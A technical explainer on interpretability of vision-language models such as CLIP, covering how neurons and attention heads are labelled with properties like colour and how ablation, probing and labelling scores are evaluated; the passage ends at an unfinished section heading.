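# Finding the neurons and attention heads that respond to specific visual properties in vision-language models

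## Vision-language models, their components, and what it means to respond to a property

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. There are two main kinds. A contrastive model turns an image and a text into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A generative model takes an image with a prompt and writes an answer. Both kinds have many small parts, some of which seem to respond mainly to one property that a person can name, such as colour, shape, number, place or written text. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, look for such parts, label them, and use the labels to inspect a model or change what it does. They use "component" to mean any part they study on its own, whether a neuron, an attention head, or a feature that a second network has learned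 to pick out of the first one's activity.

"This head responds to colour" can mean at least three different things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the others. Understanding the differences requires knowing how these models compute their outputs.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. To cover a wide range of concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The text is the only supervision, since nobody sorted the images into categories.

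Two networks train side by side, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) into a vector space common to both, the shared image-text space. CLIP compares an image $I$ with a text $t$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

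$M_{\text{image}}(I)$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ are the output vectors of the two encoders. The numerator is their dot product and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so the value depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

At each training step, the model takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes all $N \times N$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to mismatched ones. The training loss pushes the true similarities up and the others down, both across the texts for each image and across the images for each text. Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$, so each image had one matching text and 32,767 mismatched ones. The model can lower the loss by encoding any property that helps tell them apart, which can include colour, place, the number of objects, or words on a sign. The loss does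 not reward keeping each property in its own component, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it does this.

Zero-shot classification, which means classification without further training, uses the same comparison. Each class name goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns the resulting sentences into vectors, and the prediction is the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The template helps because the training texts were usually sentences. Extra words in the template can also resolve ambiguity. For example, adding "a type of pet" makes it clear that "boxer" means the dog and not the athlete.

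A small example, with three dimensions where a real CLIP has 512 or more. Let the vector for a photograph be $(2, 1, 2)$, the vector for "a photo of a bus" $(2, 2, 1)$, and the vector for "a photo of a bicycle" $(1, -2, 2)$. All three have length 3. The dot product with the bus text is $4 + 2 + 2 = 8$, which gives a similarity of $8/9 \approx 0.89$. With the bicycle text it is $2 - 2 + 4 = 4$, or $0.44$. The answer is "bus". For probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned scale and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total. A scale of 1 would give 61% to 39%, and a scale of 10 gives about 99% to 1%. (In training the scale started near 14, with a cap at 100.)

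A text therefore corresponds to a direction in the space. Subtracting the bicycle vector from the bus vector gives $(1, 4, -1)$, and the further an image vector extends in that direction, the higher CLIP scores the image for "bus" relative to "bicycle". The same comparison works for any vector in the space, including one that represents only part of the model's computation.

### Inside the image encoder

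Radford and colleagues built some image encoders as ResNets, an older convolutional design, and others as vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). One of the transformers is ViT-L/14, where L means "large" and 14 is the side length of each image patch in pixels.

The encoder first cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels, or 588 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers called a token. The encoder adds a learned position vector to each token, which otherwise wouldn't include its patch's location in the image. Then it puts one extra token, the class token, in front, for a total of 257. The class token starts out the same for every image, so any information it later holds about the picture must come from the patches. Its final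 state becomes CLIP's image representation.

Attention heads do that carrying. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, each with an attention block of 16 heads followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by $\sqrt{64}$, and applies a softmax, which yields attention weights that sum to 1. What the head then writes to the class token is a weighted sum over all tokens:

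$$h_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i=0}^{256} \alpha_i \, W_{VO} \, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the current vector of token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight from the class token to it, and $W_{VO}$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output steps. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that the weights, which determine where information comes from, are separable from the matrix, which determines what gets copied. So a heatmap of a head attending to a red car doesn't show whether the head copies the car's colour, its shape, or something else.

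MLP blocks process each token separately. In ViT-L/14, each block has 4,096 neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the token with its input weights and passes the result through a non-linearity called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. This gives the neuron's activation, a single number per token. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the token. A neuron can therefore change the token only along one line, unlike a head, which can change it along many. The image encoder has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons in total.

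None of these blocks overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum. After the last layer a matrix $P$ projects the class token from 1,024 numbers down to the 768 of the shared image-text space. Because $P$ is linear, the whole image representation is a sum as well, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write as

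$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

with $Z^0$ the starting tokens, $\text{MSA}^l$ the output of the attention block in layer $l$, and $\text{MLP}^l$ that of its MLP block. Every term lies in the space where texts name directions. (The attention terms split further, head by head, which is what makes it possible to label single heads with text.)

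The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread. It can still account for the final normalisation, because for any one image this amounts to fixed factors and an offset, which can be distributed across the terms. The formula fits the ResNet versions of CLIP less well. They apply a non-linearity after each residual connection, so the contributions of their early layers do not simply add up to the output, as *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes.

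A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output through the residual stream without passing through later layers. But later layers also take the component's output as input. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when a researcher alters the component and lets the later layers respond. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) includes the direct path in this change, so the term there means the component's overall effect. An early neuron may have almost no direct effect and still change the output substantially through later layers.

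### Joining an image encoder to a language model

Generative vision-language models often contain a CLIP encoder. LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has one of the simplest designs. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encodes the image, a learned projector converts the patch vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the prompt. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the later LLaVA-1.5 converts 576 image vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), training begins by updating only the projector, using captioned images. Other models use more elaborate connections, such as gated cross-attention in Flamingo and a module called the Q-former in BLIP-2.

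In vision-language models that generate text, the output to explain is a probability for each possible next word, rather than a vector to compare with a caption. The components are spread across two networks, one of which also handles grammar and general knowledge, so switching off a head can disrupt an answer about colour for reasons that have little to do with visual processing.

### Three things "responds to colour" can mean

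The weakest claim is correlation, meaning that the component's activation rises with colour. Researchers can check this by running images through the model and recording activations, or by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the colour from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about colour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that can be decoded in this way from information that later computation uses. Confounding can also produce a correlation. Blue photographs tend to contain sky or sea, so a head that tracks open landscape will correlate with blue.

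A stronger claim is contribution, which means that the component writes colour information into the output. In CLIP, the test is to compute the dot product of the component's direct effect with a difference of two text vectors (a text describing red minus a text describing blue) and check whether the result changes with the colour of the image. This calculation is exact for the direct path but leaves out any effect the component has through later components.

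A component is causally necessary for judging colour if the model needs it to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the test as removing the component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which places intervention above correlation, and argue that evidence from a lower rung cannot support a claim on a higher one. Even an accurate probe cannot establish necessity, because it shows only correlation.

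"Remove" needs a definition. The usual choice in work on CLIP is mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution $c(I)$ on each image with its average over a dataset $D$:

$$c(I) \;\rightarrow\; \bar{c} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{J \in D} c(J)$$

Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's contribution that is the same for every image and removes the part that varies. Setting the contribution to zero would also remove the constant part, which could give later layers inputs unlike any they received during training. The result of mean ablation depends on the images in $D$. If they are all red, the average includes the component's response to red, and the ablation adds that response to every image's computation. Researchers can mean-ablate only the component's direct effect, leaving the rest of the computation unchanged, or ablate the component itself and rerun the later layers. The two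 methods can give different results.

This invented example uses a head in a late layer of a CLIP model and 200 photographs of toy cars, 100 red and 100 blue, each at a different spot on a grey table. The model classifies each photograph as "a photo of a red car" or "a photo of a blue car". Its margin, the similarity to the red text minus the similarity to the blue text, is +0.10 for every red car and −0.10 for every blue car, so it classifies all 200 correctly. The head's output vector has length 5 for red cars and 1 for blue cars. Its direct effect on the margin is +0.02 for red cars and −0.02 for blue cars, a fifth of the total. Mean-ablation removes this effect and shrinks the margin to ±0.08, but the model still classifies all 200 correctly. The head's output correlates strongly with colour and contributes to the margin, but the head isn't necessary for correct classification here because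 other heads supply the rest of the margin.

If the head's output were rotated to point in a direction that $P$ maps to zero, a probe on the head would still read the colour perfectly. Such directions exist because $P$ maps 1,024 numbers to 768, which sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. The head would then contribute nothing directly to $P$'s output, and removing it would change nothing if no later component reads that direction.

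Or suppose the head's output has length 3 whatever the colour, and marks the patches that show the car so that a later head can collect the colour from them. Mean-ablation spreads the mark to the patches that show the table, so the later head collects mostly grey and accuracy falls to chance. The model needs this head to judge colour, even though the head's output contains no colour information. Ablating only the head's direct effect would have missed this dependence, because the drop in accuracy comes entirely through a later layer.

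| Invented head | Output length, red / blue | Share of the ±0.10 margin | Accuracy after full ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes colour, as other heads do | 5 / 1 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Holds colour in a direction that $P$ discards | 5 / 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Marks where the car is | 3 / 3 | 0 | 50% |

Most people would call the head in the top row a "colour head", even though removing it changes no answers, so an ablation that changes nothing does not refute a label. An ablation that does change answers does not establish the label either, because necessity, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines it, leaves open what information the component carries. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and recommend using the proposed role to predict what should change and what should not. For example, removing a true colour head should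 hurt judgements of colour but not of shape, whereas removing a head that marks positions should hurt both about equally. Any finding of necessity also applies only to the images tested, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that another feature might compensate on a different distribution.

### Random controls and components with several meanings

Almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. A random control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components. It should use the same number of components (the appendix to *RECAP* (2026) compares its selected heads with "random heads of matched count") and preferably take them from the same layers. If the late layers write most of the output, intervening on any small set of late heads would lower accuracy more than intervening on random heads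 from the whole network, whatever the late heads encoded.

Controls matter for correlations as well. If we test all 384 heads of ViT-L/14 for a link with colour at the usual 5% threshold, about 19 will pass by chance even if none is related to colour. Among the 98,304 neurons, about 4,900 will pass by chance. Joshi and colleagues warn of this problem, writing that even well-designed metrics can validate structure no different from a random baseline.

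A component may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might fire strongly for red objects and somewhat less strongly for clocks. If its top 20 images are all red, someone who looks only at those will label it "red", which is correct but omits clocks. Mean-ablating the neuron to affect colour recognition would also remove its contribution to recognising clocks, a side effect that the label gives no reason to expect. Sparse autoencoders are small networks intended to separate such mixtures by rewriting a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

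## Naming neurons from the images that activate them

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the images with the highest values. If they all show dogs, the researcher might label the neuron "dog". Doing this by hand is impractical for a hundred thousand neurons, so researchers have tried to automate it, mostly on ordinary image classifiers and sometimes on CLIP. The resulting labels describe what activates a neuron but not what it contributes to the network's output.

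### Comparing activation maps with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the guess with a measurement. They assembled a dataset, Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels, so the dataset records both that a photograph contains a lamp and where the lamp is.

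They studied convolutional networks, where a neuron (they call it a unit) produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit $k$ they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. The score for a concept $c$ compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$, summed over the images $x$:

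$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the bars denote the number of pixels. A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if its score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score.

Suppose the whole dataset had a million pixels. The unit is then active on 5,000 of them. If lamps cover 3,000 pixels and 1,000 of the active pixels fall on lamps, the union is $5{,}000 + 3{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 7{,}000$ and the IoU is $1/7 \approx 0.14$. The unit gets the label "lamp", although four fifths of its active area is outside lamps. The threshold is low enough that when the active region and the concept are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area.

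The same two thresholds have the reverse effect for common colours. If black covers 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit that fires only on black has an intersection of 5,000 and a union of 200,000, so it fails with a ratio of 0.025. No unit can pass as a detector of a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, however well it tracks that colour. This method therefore probably undercounts colour detectors.

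Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and judged whether the label described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of human-written labels in the same two layers.

Their most informative experiment tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. Rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network could undo it. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did. If most directions in the layer had a nameable meaning, the two counts would have been about the same. This is good evidence that single neurons match human concepts better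 than random directions do, though it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

The method can only find concepts that are in Broden. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that overlap does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, mainly a ResNet version. They labelled neurons in the final convolutional layer by hand, using the dataset images that most activated each neuron, the English words that most activated it when rendered as images, and feature visualisation. Feature visualisation starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to maximise the neuron's activation.

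Their best-known find is a "Spider-Man" neuron. It fires for photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, for comics and drawings of the character, and for an image of the word "spider". For comparison they took a face-detecting neuron from Inception-V1, an older classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. A photograph, a line drawing and a printed word share almost no colours or shapes, so no simple visual feature can explain the CLIP neuron's response. (The same breadth makes CLIP open to typographic attacks.)

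Some neurons respond to particular people. The group collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly. Dozens of neurons respond to emotions, including one that fires for both smiles and the word "joy". Region neurons fire for place names, architecture, clothing and the faces of a region's most common ethnicity, and many also fire for the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, the five most activating words were all geographic. The group estimates that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

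Other neurons distinguish how many copies of a thing are present, or respond to a colour. The yellow neuron also fires for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The label "responds to yellow" is accurate, but what the neuron detects is closer to the idea of yellow than to a range of wavelengths.

In a sample of 50 neurons, the group judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. Failing to find a neuron for something also doesn't mean the model can't recognise it. OpenAI noted in its announcement of the work that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

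### Labels from captions and word lists

Hernandez and colleagues escaped the fixed vocabulary in 2022 with MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions. They collected people's descriptions of the images that most activate a neuron, and trained a captioning model to predict them. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains that MILAN chooses among descriptions by pointwise mutual information with the active image regions. In its weighted form, the score of a description $d$ for a set of regions $E$ is

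$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises descriptions that would be likely for any neuron. Suppose "an animal" has probability 0.20 given the regions and 0.10 in general, while "a dog's ear" has probabilities 0.05 and 0.001. With $\lambda = 1$, descriptions are ranked by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2 for "an animal" and 50 for "a dog's ear", so "a dog's ear" is chosen even though it is less probable given the regions.

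Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for human descriptions by using CLIP as a dictionary. The network under study can be any vision model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pass $N$ unlabelled images and $M$ words through CLIP, and record the dot product of every image vector with every word vector in an $N \times M$ matrix $P$.
2. Pass the same images through the network under study, and record the neuron's average activation on each. This gives a list $q$ of $N$ numbers.
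3. Compare $q$ with every column of $P$. The neuron's label is the word whose column matches best.

A neuron that fires on the images CLIP scores highly for "striped" gets the label "striped", so no one has to label the images by hand. Cosine similarity did poorly at comparing the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng chose a softened version of the mutual-information score, in which each image counts in proportion to its chance of being among those that activate the neuron most.

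CLIP-Dissect tests its labels on the final layer of a classifier, where the correct label is the class name. Choosing from 20,000 common English words, it produced labels with an average similarity of 0.53 to the class names, as measured by a sentence encoder, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. On a scene classifier, with the same images and word list for both methods, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of neurons and Network Dissection for 44%. Hidden neurons are harder, since training doesn't force each one to stand for something with a name. The two researchers who ran these tests also judged the descriptions of 500 random neurons and rated 65.5% of them a good match.

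*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the multimodal model that produces these labels limits their quality. If CLIP can't tell two textures apart, its labels won't distinguish them. Using CLIP-Dissect on CLIP's own neurons is more problematic, because the model being labeled and the model supplying the labels have the same blind spots. The survey also describes a successor, Describe-and-Dissect, in which a generative vision-language model describes the top images and a language model merges the descriptions.

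### Agents that design their own images

In a fixed set of images, two properties can occur together so often that their effects can't be separated. If every bus in the set is red and little else is, the activations can't show whether a neuron responds to red or to buses. MAIA, an agent introduced by Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, can make images that separate the two properties. It is a language model that can see images and write code to run experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), the prompt for a MAIA agent lists tools for fetching the real images that most activate a neuron, generating images from text, editing existing images, and measuring the neuron's activation on the images the agent makes. The agent tries one to three prompts or edits at a time and revises its hypothesis after each result. If it is still going after 25 rounds, it receives a further prompt to conclude.

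To test the red-bus neuron, an agent could repaint the bus blue in one of the top images and generate an image of a red apple. Suppose the activation is 9 on the original, 2 on the blue bus and 8 on the apple. This is much stronger evidence that the neuron responds to red than another hundred photographs of red buses would be. But the agent changed only the image, not the neuron, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses the activation to judge colour.

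MAIA doesn't always produce a description. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4 model, about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer had no description after the first run. Other vision-language models failed to write working code or lost track of the images in a long prompt. Later agents use the same design with fewer constraints. SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse earlier results, and it runs on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

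Most labelling methods from 2026 also propose a label and then try to check it. *LINE* (2026) has a language model refine its proposals over several rounds using generated images, and needs no training. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds new inputs from the proposed concept and checks whether the neuron's activation changes as it should if the label is correct. It criticises earlier methods, including MAIA, for concentrating on highly activating images and overlooking the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. That criticism seems right for methods that must always return a name, since they will name a meaningless neuron too. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrastive examples to the evidence a vision-language model uses to propose labels, and applies this to both sparse-autoencoder features of CLIP and ResNet neurons.

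### What the top images leave out

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what it responds to. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes an Africa neuron that the word "Ghana" activates more than any other word. The researchers labelled more than 400 images from across its activation range, without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would call this a neuron for African countries. They would miss that it responds to ethnicity in most of the images that activate it, which is the important finding for anyone checking a model for bias.

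Feature visualisation synthesises an image that usually activates a neuron more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such images reveal how a network processes natural ones. They used the final layer of Inception-V1, where each neuron corresponds to a known class. If the synthesised "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means the synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The similarity rose only in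 the last third.

They also proved a more general limit. Knowing exactly which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those values are, doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between the two values, unless one also has strong further knowledge about the neuron. Knowing that it belongs to a neural network or that its response is convex isn't enough. They also found that someone able to modify a network can change its visualisations with almost no effect on accuracy. They advise using feature visualisation for exploring rather than confirming, and always together with real images.

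This criticism doesn't apply to the Spider-Man result, which is based on photographs, drawings and words. The figure of 76% interpretable neurons is less reliable because it depended partly on visualisations.

### Scoring labels with generated images

Text-to-image models offer another kind of synthetic picture, one that looks like a photograph of whatever the label names. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built a benchmark on this. They give the label to an image generator, run the generated images through the network, and compare the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their two scores is the AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

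$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

$A_0$ holds the activations on the control photographs and $A_1$ those on the generated images. A useless label scores about 0.5. The other score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

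Generated images might have the same fault as feature visualisations, so Kopf and colleagues compared them with real ones. Output neurons of four classifiers activated slightly more for generated images of a class than for real ones, but the difference was small compared with its spread. True class names scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. These results are reassuring about objects, but less so about colours or textures, which the check didn't cover.

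The benchmark then compared three labelling methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six vision models. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which searches a set of labelled images for the concept that a neuron separates best from the rest, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, though it has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", are hard for an image generator to draw, so the test may partly explain its low scores.

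Every method scored lower in the early layers, where Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures. Labels for simple visual properties may therefore be the least reliable or the hardest to test, and these results don't show which.

### Testing the tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the scores themselves, and theirs is the strongest recent work on the question. They showed that nearly all existing evaluations compare two lists: the neuron's activation on each image, and whether the concept is present in it. The evaluations differ in how they turn the two lists into a score. Let $A$ be the set of images that strongly activate the neuron and $C$ the set that contain the concept. Then

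$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Bau and colleagues showed people a neuron's top images and asked whether the label fit, which measures only recall. To see why this is a problem, suppose that a neuron fires on exactly the 100 photographs, out of 1,000, that show something red. Twenty of those show red buses, and 400 of the 1,000 show bright colours, including all the red ones.

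| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red bus" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| "red" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "bright colours" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Recall can't tell "red" from the vaguer label, and precision can't tell it from the narrower one. IoU identifies the right answer.

Generated images have the second problem. Suppose all red things activate this neuron equally. Generated pictures of red buses then activate it as much as those of assorted red things, and the control photographs are the same for both labels. Both sets of pictures activate the neuron more than the 900 photographs without red and as much as the other 100, so both labels get an AUC of 0.9. *CoSy* can expose a label that is plainly wrong, but a high score doesn't show that the label is broad enough.

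Oikarinen and colleagues devised a test for each of these two kinds of error. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of the positive entries from the correct concept list, imitating a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random positives until there are twice as many, imitating a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They tested 18 scores on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons. To pass a test, a score had to fall for at least 90% of neurons. Only five scores passed throughout: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

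A second experiment used neurons with a known function, such as those for output classes, and measured how well each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0. The table shows results for some common scores. Its test columns give the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Score | Labels too narrow | Labels too broad | Ranking of known neurons |
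|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Most of the failures happen because neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one image in a thousand, a score that mainly reflects the other 999 barely changes when the neuron is given a different label. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to fire rarely, so the choice of score matters most for them.

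The two correlation rows differ only in the images. To save effort, researchers often score a label on a neuron's top images plus an equal number of random ones, which is enough to make a good metric fail. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses this shortcut. It labels features from up to five top samples, then computes F1 on held-out positives and random negatives. It reports that F1 typically rises by about 0.2 early on when the labelling model is also given attention heatmaps. But if a feature responds to dogs and its label is "animals", every positive will fit, and a handful of random images may well contain no other animal, so the broad label can still score well. A gain on this test could therefore come from labels that fit the top samples better without being more specific.

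Scoring on a simple random sample avoids the bias, but the sample must be large if the neuron rarely fires. For a neuron that fires on one image in a thousand, 50 random images contain on average 0.05 that activate it. A usable sample therefore needs many thousands of images, each judged for whether the concept is present.

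## Splitting CLIP's output by attention head and labelling each head with text

Labels based on a neuron's top images describe what activates it. In CLIP, researchers can also label a component by what it adds directly to the image representation, because that contribution is in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. To label attention heads this way, Gandelsman and colleagues split the image representation into one vector per head. For each head, they collected its vectors over many images and searched a list of sentences for the ones that best describe how those vectors vary. For some heads, nearly all the best sentences concern one property, such as colour or the number of objects.

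### From layers to heads and patches

The image representation is a sum of the contributions of all attention and MLP blocks. The output of an attention block is also a sum, over its heads and over the tokens that each head attends to. Substituting one sum into the other splits the attention part of the representation into very small pieces:

$$c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}, \qquad \sum_{l} P\,[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{l,\,h,\,i} c_{i,l,h}$$

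The index $l$ runs over layers, $h$ over heads and $i$ over tokens, where token 0 is the class token and the rest are patches. ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these pieces, each a vector of 768 numbers in the shared image-text space. Summing the pieces over all tokens gives one head's contribution, $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$, and summing them over all layers and heads gives one patch's contribution, $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$.

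Suppose a model had only two heads and two patches, and we take the dot product of each head's contribution from each patch with the text vector for "a photo of a bus". Head A adds 0.05 from the left patch and 0.01 from the right, and head B adds 0.02 from the left and 0 from the right. The total of 0.08 splits into 0.06 and 0.02 by head, and into 0.07 and 0.01 by patch. Head A therefore contributes most of the total, mainly from the left side of the picture. The split by patch gives a heatmap for any text, which Gandelsman and colleagues also used to outline objects.

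The heatmap needs careful interpretation. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out that the tokens in such a split belong to the component's input, not to the input image. By layer 20, earlier attention layers have moved information between tokens, so the token at the position of a wheel may contain information about the whole bus.

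Layer normalisation complicates the sum slightly. Before the final projection, CLIP rescales the class token $x$ to

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gandelsman and colleagues record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the model processes the image, so for that image both are just numbers. They then merge the factor in front of $x$ into $P$ and divide the bracket equally among the pieces $c_{i,l,h}$. The normalisation at the entrance of each attention block is easier to handle. It replaces $z_i$ with its normalised version inside the formula, and the block's output still enters the sum as before.

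This treatment keeps $\sigma$ fixed even when a researcher removes a head. In the real model, removing a head might lower $\sigma$ from 2.0 to 1.9, which would increase every other contribution by about 5%. This hardly matters for classification, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the image vector.

### Why the work concentrates on the last four layers

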